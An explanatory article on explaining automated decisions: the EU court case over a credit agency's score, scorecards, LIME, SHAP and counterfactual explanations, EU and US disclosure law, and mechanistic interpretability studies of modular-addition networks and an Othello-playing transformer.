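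The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. CK asked a Vienna court to enforce the 2019 ruling, and the court saw clear signs that this was untrue. Her score suggested very good credit standing, yet the real assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation was apparently unfaithful, like the lender's letter in the background section.

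The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required the agency to disclose all this.

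### What the Court requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation is mainly meant to let the person contest the decision, so CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

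The Court held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not learn from either why they were refused. It also held that a company must explain its model even if it is complicated. One acceptable approach might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be in plain language and also match how the decision was made. The Court told the agency to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK.

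If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK might therefore never see the formula, but someone independent of the agency could check it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that such rulings also bind other national courts facing a similar issue.

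### A scorecard built from past loans

Lenders were scoring applicants long before they used opaque models. A traditional scorecard is a table that gives points for each answer on an application. To build one, an analyst collects old loans whose outcomes are known, divides each variable into bands, and compares how often each band occurs among repaid and defaulted loans. A common formula is

points = 20 × log₂(share of repaid loans in the band ÷ share of defaulted loans in the band)

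With this scale, every 20 points double the odds of repayment. Here are 1,000 invented loans:

| Band | Repaid | Defaulted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 600 | 50 | +32 |
| One or more late payments | 200 | 150 | −32 |
| Debt ratio below 35% | 480 | 60 | +20 |
| Debt ratio of 35% or more | 320 | 140 | −16 |

People with no late payments account for 75% of the repaid loans and 25% of the defaulted ones. The ratio is 3, so having no late payments adds 20 × log₂3, or about 32 points, and having late payments subtracts the same amount. If the lender starts everyone at 600, an applicant with late payments and a high debt ratio scores 600 − 32 − 16, or 552.

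This addition counts some risk twice if people with late payments also tend to have high debts. Analysts therefore usually fit a logistic regression to the band values, which adjusts the points for the overlap. They have no outcomes for the people the lender refused, much as the pneumonia records had none for patients treated at home.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research showing that banks often prefer simple models that are accurate enough. With a scorecard, a loan officer can see what each answer contributed to the score. An opaque score might come from a neural network or hundreds of decision trees, where the effect of one answer depends on the others and there is no table of points. Rudin would tell the lender to use the scorecard. A lender that keeps the opaque model needs an after-the-fact explanation.

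### LIME: a simple model near one applicant

The usual methods need only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. To test them, suppose an opaque model happens to compute the following, although the lender can't see it:

risk of default (%) = 4 + 0.2 × debt ratio + 0.4 × debt ratio × late payments

An applicant has a debt ratio of 40% and two late payments. The model gives a risk of 4 + 8 + 32, or 44%, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%.

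Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It replaces the opaque model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near a single case:

1. Create variations of the applicant by changing the inputs.
2. Run the opaque model on each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few variables, to the results.

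LIME normally uses thousands of random variations, but four are enough here. All four are equally far from the applicant, so they get equal weight.

| Debt ratio | Late payments | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 22% |
| 30% | 3 | 46% |
| 50% | 1 | 34% |
| 50% | 3 | 74% |

The average risk is 34% at the lower debt ratio and 54% at the higher one, so each percentage point of debt adds one point of risk. The same comparison for late payments gives 28% and 60%, or 16 points for each late payment. The simple model is therefore

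risk ≈ 44 + 1 × (debt ratio − 40) + 16 × (late payments − 2)

If the applicant's debt ratio fell to 38%, both models would predict a risk of 42%. But for someone with a debt ratio of 20% and no late payments, the opaque model predicts 8%, while the simple model predicts −8%, which is impossible. The user has to decide how similar to the applicant a case must be to count as near. If the variations are random, two runs can also produce different explanations of the same refusal.

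LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. But the students had studied machine learning, so the result is better evidence that LIME helps developers than that it would help CK.

### Shapley values and SHAP

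SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input variables. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

The method needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the baseline is a borrower with a debt ratio of 20% and no late payments, whose predicted risk is 8%. SHAP has to divide the 36-point difference between the two variables, so it switches them to the applicant's values one at a time:

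| Debt ratio | Late payments | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8% |
| 40% | 0 | 12% |
| 20% | 2 | 24% |
| 40% | 2 | 44% |

If the debt ratio changes first, it adds 4 points and the late payments then add 32. If the late payments change first, they add 16 points and the debt ratio then adds 20. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages them:

debt ratio: (4 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12

late payments: (32 + 16) ÷ 2 = 24

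The two contributions add up to 36. For n variables, the general formula for the contribution of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i. With two variables, both possible sets get a weight of one half, as in the calculation above.

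Shapley proved that no other formula meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the contributions must add up to the total, and a participant who never changes the result must get nothing. But the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables form over a million sets, so software usually approximates the answer or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

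### The baseline and correlated variables

Changing the baseline can reverse the explanation without any change to the model or the applicant. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with an accepted borrower who has a debt ratio of 25%, two late payments and a risk of 29%. Both have the same number of late payments, so the entire 15-point difference in risk is attributed to the debt ratio. If the lender instead compares the applicant with an accepted borrower who has a 40% debt ratio and one late payment, the entire 16-point difference is attributed to the late payments.

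Both answers are arithmetically correct. SHAP software usually averages over many background cases, which makes the result less dependent on any one borrower, but someone still has to choose those cases. A statement such as "late payments added 24 points" is therefore incomplete without the comparison group.

Correlated variables cause another problem. Even if nearly everyone with two late payments also has high debts, the SHAP calculation uses the model's prediction for someone with two late payments and a debt ratio of 20%. The lender has almost no data on such people to show whether that prediction, 24%, is sensible.

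Some versions of SHAP avoid these unrealistic combinations by filling in missing values from people who resemble the applicant. This can produce a worse error. Take the threshold model from the background section, which refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 35% and never receives data on late payments. It refuses four of the eight past borrowers, so without any information the chance of refusal is 50%. For loan 8, which has three late payments, the two versions work out like this:

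| What the calculation knows | Refusal rate, filling in from all borrowers | Refusal rate, filling in from similar borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Debt ratio only | 100% | 100% |
| Late payments only | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| **Contribution of debt ratio** | **50 points** | **25 points** |
| **Contribution of late payments** | **0 points** | **25 points** |

In the last column, late payments get half the credit because every past borrower with three late payments also had a debt ratio above 35%. That split is false as an explanation of the model, though it may be useful to someone studying borrowers. A lender explaining a refusal should therefore use the version that fills in values from all borrowers, even though some of the resulting combinations are unrealistic.

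### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result closely matches a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2018. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. A program can search for the changed application that minimises

λ × (model's output − desired output)² + distance from the real application

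The first term rewards reaching the desired result, and the second rewards staying close to the real applicant. The program raises λ until the result is close enough to the desired one.

The refused applicant has two simple ways to reach a risk of 30% or less. Reducing the debt ratio from 40% to 26% brings the risk to exactly 30%, and having one late payment instead of two brings it to 28%. Which change is smaller depends on how many percentage points of debt count as much as one late payment. The debt change is smaller if that number is 20, but larger if it is ten.

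The smallest change that would have reversed a decision may be one the applicant can't make. In Górski's example, a model refuses a 55-year-old but would have approved the same applicant at 50 or younger. Researchers therefore distinguish counterfactuals from recourse, which is limited to changes the person can make, such as cancelling credit cards. But a counterfactual that offers no practical way to get approved can still be grounds for a challenge. CK would want to know if changing only her sex or address would have reversed the decision to refuse her the contract.

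A counterfactual is easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether the decision is different, but it reveals very little else. The lender can choose among several true counterfactuals, and the one it sends may not mention the variable the applicant would most want to dispute. A counterfactual also does not guarantee a future loan, since the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant has made the change, such as paying off a debt.

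### When the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can rank the same applicant's problems differently. LIME gave one point of risk for each percentage point of debt ratio and 16 for each late payment. To put these on a common scale, suppose applicants' debt ratios typically vary by 20 percentage points and their late payments by one. The debt ratio then gets 20 points and late payments get 16. SHAP, with its original baseline, gave them 12 and 24. Both calculations are correct, but LIME measured the effect of small changes near the applicant, while SHAP divided the gap between the applicant's score and a particular baseline among the factors.

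In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data that included records of loans and of the COMPAS defendants, and found that they often disagreed about which variables mattered most. Data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their own work and often resolved it with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. That is an unsafe way to choose what to tell a refused borrower. Lenders can also give explanations that look harmless while the model discriminates, so regulators need to test the model itself.

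Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim showed in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that better software can't fix part of the problem. Their result covers SHAP and any other method with two properties. The contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and the contributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each.

Suppose two models use only the debt ratio, and both predict a risk of 8% at the baseline ratio of 20% and 44% at the applicant's ratio of 40%. SHAP contributions must add up to the difference between these predictions, so the debt ratio gets 36 points in both models. In the first model, risk rises steadily with debt, so paying off a little would lower the predicted risk. In the second, risk peaks at a debt ratio of 35% and falls slightly after that, so paying off a little would raise it. The applicant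 can't tell from the 36 points which model the lender uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many variables and averaged baselines. For flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, using the contributions to predict how the model responds to small changes can be no better than guessing. A large positive SHAP value therefore doesn't guarantee that reducing the variable will reduce the score, and SHAP values alone can't be relied on to identify which variables a model would respond to.

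The theorems don't show that SHAP values divide the difference from a baseline incorrectly, or that they mislead in every real model. If the lender knows that the model is linear, for instance, the contributions and the baseline together show whether increasing each variable raises or lowers the score. The proofs also don't cover LIME in general, though that isn't evidence that LIME is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what to find out and then testing the model directly. The lender can rerun the application with less debt to see whether that would have helped, which is how a program checks a counterfactual.

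### The law in the EU

As of December 2026, a refused borrower in the EU may have rights under three laws. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. Górski explains that its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of the consumer's personal data. The lender must then clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that the same article also gives consumers the right to request human intervention, express a view, and have both the assessment and the decision reviewed. According to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*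 (2026), from the Austrian retail association Handelsverband, the directive's rules took effect across Europe on 20 November and also affect "buy now, pay later" offers.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to certain systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry trade body, notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

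Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 86 unchanged. But the same law postponed the rules on high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, in practice, Article 86 will also apply from that later date. Even then, systems already in use will be covered only if their designs change significantly after that date.

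Article 86 may add little for borrowers because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that Article 18(8) therefore displaces it for credit scoring. This seems right for consumer loans, but Article 86 could still help someone who was refused another kind of contract because of a credit score, if a human made the final decision and the GDPR right did not apply.

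None of these laws prescribes LIME, SHAP or any other method. Before the 2025 judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court had required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the right covers the result in the person's own case. A model might usually give income the most weight, for example, but refuse one applicant because of their credit history.

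Górski wants to go further and replace technical explanations with justifications, which would set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. Górski compares this to a court judgment, which we expect to give legal reasons, not an account of the judge's neurons. In earlier studies Górski cites, lawyers found the output of explanation software alien and were unsure how to use it. A justification would probably be easier to contest. But a lender could write a persuasive justification for a refusal that the model had made on other grounds, so a faithful account of the model's calculation would need to support it.

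### The law in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It must give the reasons that actually counted, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and the rule has no exception for complex models. If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

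These notices can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that counted against them. The applicant in the example might learn only that the reasons were late payments and too much debt for their income. The notice would not have to mention that a debt ratio of 26% would have been enough for approval.

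The commentary also describes two ways to select the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

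## Addition on a clock face: a small network whose algorithm was recovered

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain a model without looking inside it. Anyone who has a network's weights can also study how it calculates its output. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small network that had learned a kind of addition. They wrote that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm, and other groups have since tested how complete their account was.

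### The task and the delayed jump

The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112. It has to add them, divide by 113 and give the remainder, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and 113 is the modulus. An ordinary clock does the same with a modulus of 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and over 200,000 weights. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

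After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but still got most of the other pairs wrong. Its accuracy on those other pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then climbed to nearly 100% at around the 10,000th. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers attributed grokking to the transformer design until others found it in simpler networks. Nanda and colleagues' networks never showed the jump without weight decay or a similar restraint, and with enough training pairs, test accuracy rose without the delay.

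### Numbers as angles

The algorithm is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2.

1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine the angles A and B with two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

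   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

   The results here are −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine of 103°, the position of 2. The network never has to subtract 7, because 9 and 2 are the same point on the circle.
3. Score each candidate answer, with angle C, by another identity:

   cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

   This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when C matches A + B.

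The right answer scores highest, but not by much. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998, so a small error in the calculation could change the answer. The network therefore repeats the process at several frequencies. At frequency 2, each number sits at twice its original angle, so the sequence goes around the circle twice.

| Candidate | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
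|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60, because only the right answer gets the top score at both frequencies. The real network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost one full turn of 113. At frequency 35, however, the same candidate gets a score of −0.990.

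### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. A pattern over 113 numbers can contain 56 frequencies. The weights that convert numbers into activations contained only six notable frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that convert the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of the same five.

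A formula that adds up the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance. The other 79 fit less well. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons' activations with the formula's values, accuracy did not change.

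They also removed the five key frequencies from the scores, and the network then did no better than guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the original, so most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same results. Each used the same method with a different set of three or four frequencies.

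Nobody could simulate 200,000 weights by hand, as Lipton's strictest test requires, but a person with a calculator can compute five cosines. The formula is still an after-the-fact explanation, but unlike the lender's letter, it passed direct tests of its faithfulness.

### Progress before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers look for it in earlier versions of the network. For each of two measures, they removed some of the frequencies from the network's scores and tracked its error.

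One measure is the network's error on the training pairs after the five key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. Between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, this error rose steadily while the ordinary training and test errors stayed flat. The network was increasingly relying on the waves, even for pairs it had already memorised.

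The other measure keeps only the key frequencies. Its error began to fall during the same period, well before the test error did. The trigonometric method was already working, but the memorised answers were still interfering with it on new pairs. From about the 9,400th pass to the 14,000th, weight decay removed most of the memorised solution, which needs larger weights. This was the last stage of a gradual process, and the test error dropped suddenly during it.

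The researchers could tell which frequencies to track only from the finished network. They mention a version that checks all 56 frequencies, but it still requires knowing in advance that the network will use waves. Neither approach predicts when the jump will come.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks and argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some of them used a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the new one the pizza.

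The pizza method uses the point halfway between two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also add up to 6, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in. The scores are

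|cos((A − B) / 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 for 3 + 3, 0.5 for 1 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7, whose midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 + 8 is also the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The clock algorithm's scores don't have this weakness, but it has to multiply its inputs together, which is harder for ordinary neurons than the operations the pizza algorithm uses.

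Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention step always gave both numbers equal weight. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. The network was right 33% of the time with only one circle and 91% of the time with three. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles. As the researchers gradually restored attention, trained networks switched from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern, and wider networks switched later.

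Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. This is a bigger limitation than the split between clock and pizza, because an algorithm recovered from one network may not apply to another that does the same task perfectly.

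### What the neurons do

Both accounts also left out how the neurons turned the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described both sets of waves but not this step. Zhong and colleagues had checked the step only by running every input.

In a pizza network, the neurons have to double an angle. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, at 90°, and their sum, 6, is at 180°. Doubling also gives the right answer for the opposite slice, since 9 is at 270° and twice that is 540°, which is also the position of 6.

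Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own direction. It is active only for midpoints within 90° of that direction, and it raises the scores of answers near twice its own angle. One neuron does this crudely, but many neurons with evenly spread directions come close to an exact integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

The integral covers a full turn. Here s is half of A + B, φ is the setting of one neuron, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron acts like one of the narrow rectangles that students add up to estimate the area under a curve. In the main network, the error was 3% to 5%. The pattern was common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had matching main frequencies in its input and output.

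The same work makes the labels less clear-cut, because the complete scores of the main pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. The pizza method fails on opposite pairs, where weaker waves at twice each main frequency compensate. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles these waves form but thought they contributed little to the final answers.

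### One scheme or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that clock and pizza are versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. In that theorem, each remainder narrows down the candidates until one is left. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency still gives higher scores to a limited set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to lead comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern.

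The scheme covers both algorithms, so it could not settle whether they differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the algorithms directly by examining the totals entering the neurons in hundreds of trained networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the published clock network, these totals formed a disc of midpoints, just as in the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock form is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

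It is now well established that networks with circular arrangements use a few frequencies and score answers with cosines that peak at a + b. The identities that Nanda and colleagues recovered describe the neurons' output accurately. But the network probably computes that output in a way closer to the pizza algorithm than to the clock algorithm, so a formula can predict a network's answers, pass removal tests and still be wrong about an intermediate step.

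McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own starting representation of each number, makes the network use only a handful of the possible frequencies instead of all of them. They don't know why this happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

Three papers from 2026 address why training finds waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves how a two-layer network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* derives the circular arrangement from the fact that neither the order nor the grouping of numbers affects their sum. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* argues that the question was still not fully answered, because a network's ability to use waves doesn't mean that training must discover them. It traces the waves to statistics of the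 training examples.

### Turning explanations into proofs

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed this idea on small networks that find the largest of several numbers. Trying every input proves a small network's accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a proof that takes less computing. A better explanation lets the proof guarantee a higher accuracy for the same amount of computing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method therefore grades an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

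Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied it to a harder relative of modular addition, in which a network receives two ways of reordering five objects and works out the effect of doing one after the other. Their proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network. Because of the task's symmetry, one input is enough.
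3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must get these right.

If the lead is 10 points and the difference can shift it by at most 6, for example, the right answer still wins.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not follow the explanation, so the method revealed gaps in their own understanding. Proofs based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

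Interventions had supported that earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not fit and got similar results. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least when a wrong explanation predicts the same outcome. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, which may be right even if the proof is too cautious to show it. Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error in their integral was below a bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when the real error was 3% to 5%.

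That caution becomes a serious obstacle in larger networks. Real weights differ from an idealised pattern in many small, unstructured ways. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each difference could have, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is worthless.

### Why large models are harder

Modular addition was an unusually favourable case. The researchers had an exact definition of the right answer and could run the network on all 12,769 inputs. Mathematicians had already developed the theory of waves on a circle, so the researchers could interpret the few sharp peaks in the Fourier transform. The network had only one task, and training removed most of what did not contribute to that task.

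Nanda and colleagues warn that even this small network took a great deal of manual work to analyze, and that larger models contain more and bigger mechanisms for much harder tasks. A later section describes how a language model adds ordinary numbers, using a network that also has to handle everything else in its training text.

The main difficulty in understanding neural networks is their complexity, since researchers can record every weight, activation and training example, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a theory of how networks learn that mostly describes broad statistics instead of each network's particular algorithm. They also point out that nobody has so far found a simple description of real training data. One line of algebra completely describes the data for modular addition, but there is no equivalent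 for the text that trains a language model. Researchers who find a pattern in a language model's weights therefore usually have no formula to compare it with.

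## Othello games and planetary orbits: whether prediction produces a model of the world

Researchers can train the kind of network used in language models on sequences from a small world whose rules they know exactly, then test whether a network that has only learned to predict the next item also contains a model of whatever produced the items. Researchers call such a model a world model, though they disagree about what counts as one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates three levels of evidence: the network's outputs obey the rules, a probe can read the state of the world from the network's activations, and editing that state inside the network changes the outputs to match. Experiments with the board game Othello found all three. Later experiments with taxi routes and planetary orbits found networks that predict very well but fail at closely related tasks.

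### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. An average move flips 2.2 discs, according to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

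For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. They did not give it the rules, a picture of the board, or any information about which squares are next to each other.

On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal Othello move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without the quarter of all possible games that start with one particular opening move, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

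### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly, but nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, did well. The researchers concluded that the Othello network stored the board in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form was simple and the labels were wrong. They replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the discs of the player whose turn it is. These are the best accuracies they report for each kind of probe:

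| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, suppose that one activation is 1 when a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours":

| Player to move | Colour of disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
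| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | 1 |

A linear probe gives this activation a fixed weight, so if it gets the colour right on black's turns, it will get it wrong on white's. A nonlinear probe can learn to reverse the reading on every other move. On average over a game, about half the squares are occupied, so a linear probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, as this one was.

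In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, because the rules are the same for both players. But people see black and white when they look at an Othello board, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". When a probe fails, the representation may still be readable using labels that nobody has tried. Othello had only a few plausible sets of labels to try, which is unlikely to be true of a network trained on ordinary text.

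Even a high score needs a baseline, because a program could guess much of the board without working out any flips, for example from who last played on each square and how long ago. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how accurate such guessing is and how much the network's activations add. It finds that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

### Whether the network uses the board

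*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the concern that the nonlinear probes might calculate the board themselves rather than finding it in the model's activations. The moves determine the board completely, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the colours from activations that recorded only the moves.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check for probes of language models. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called its selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is much better evidence about the network, because its selectivity is 26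 points rather than 5. In the paper's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective.

Li and colleagues made a similar check by training their nonlinear probes on a network with random weights. Those probes got at least a quarter of the squares wrong, so they could not compute the board from just any record of the moves. The linear probe's success with the new labels further weakens the doubt, since such a simple probe could hardly work out the flips itself.

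None of this shows that the network uses the board to choose moves. For that, Li and colleagues intervened:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and read the board with their probe.
2. They picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different colour there.
3. They ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment, because later layers tended to restore the original colour.
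4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors, and the edited one averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it computes them from its internal representation of the board.

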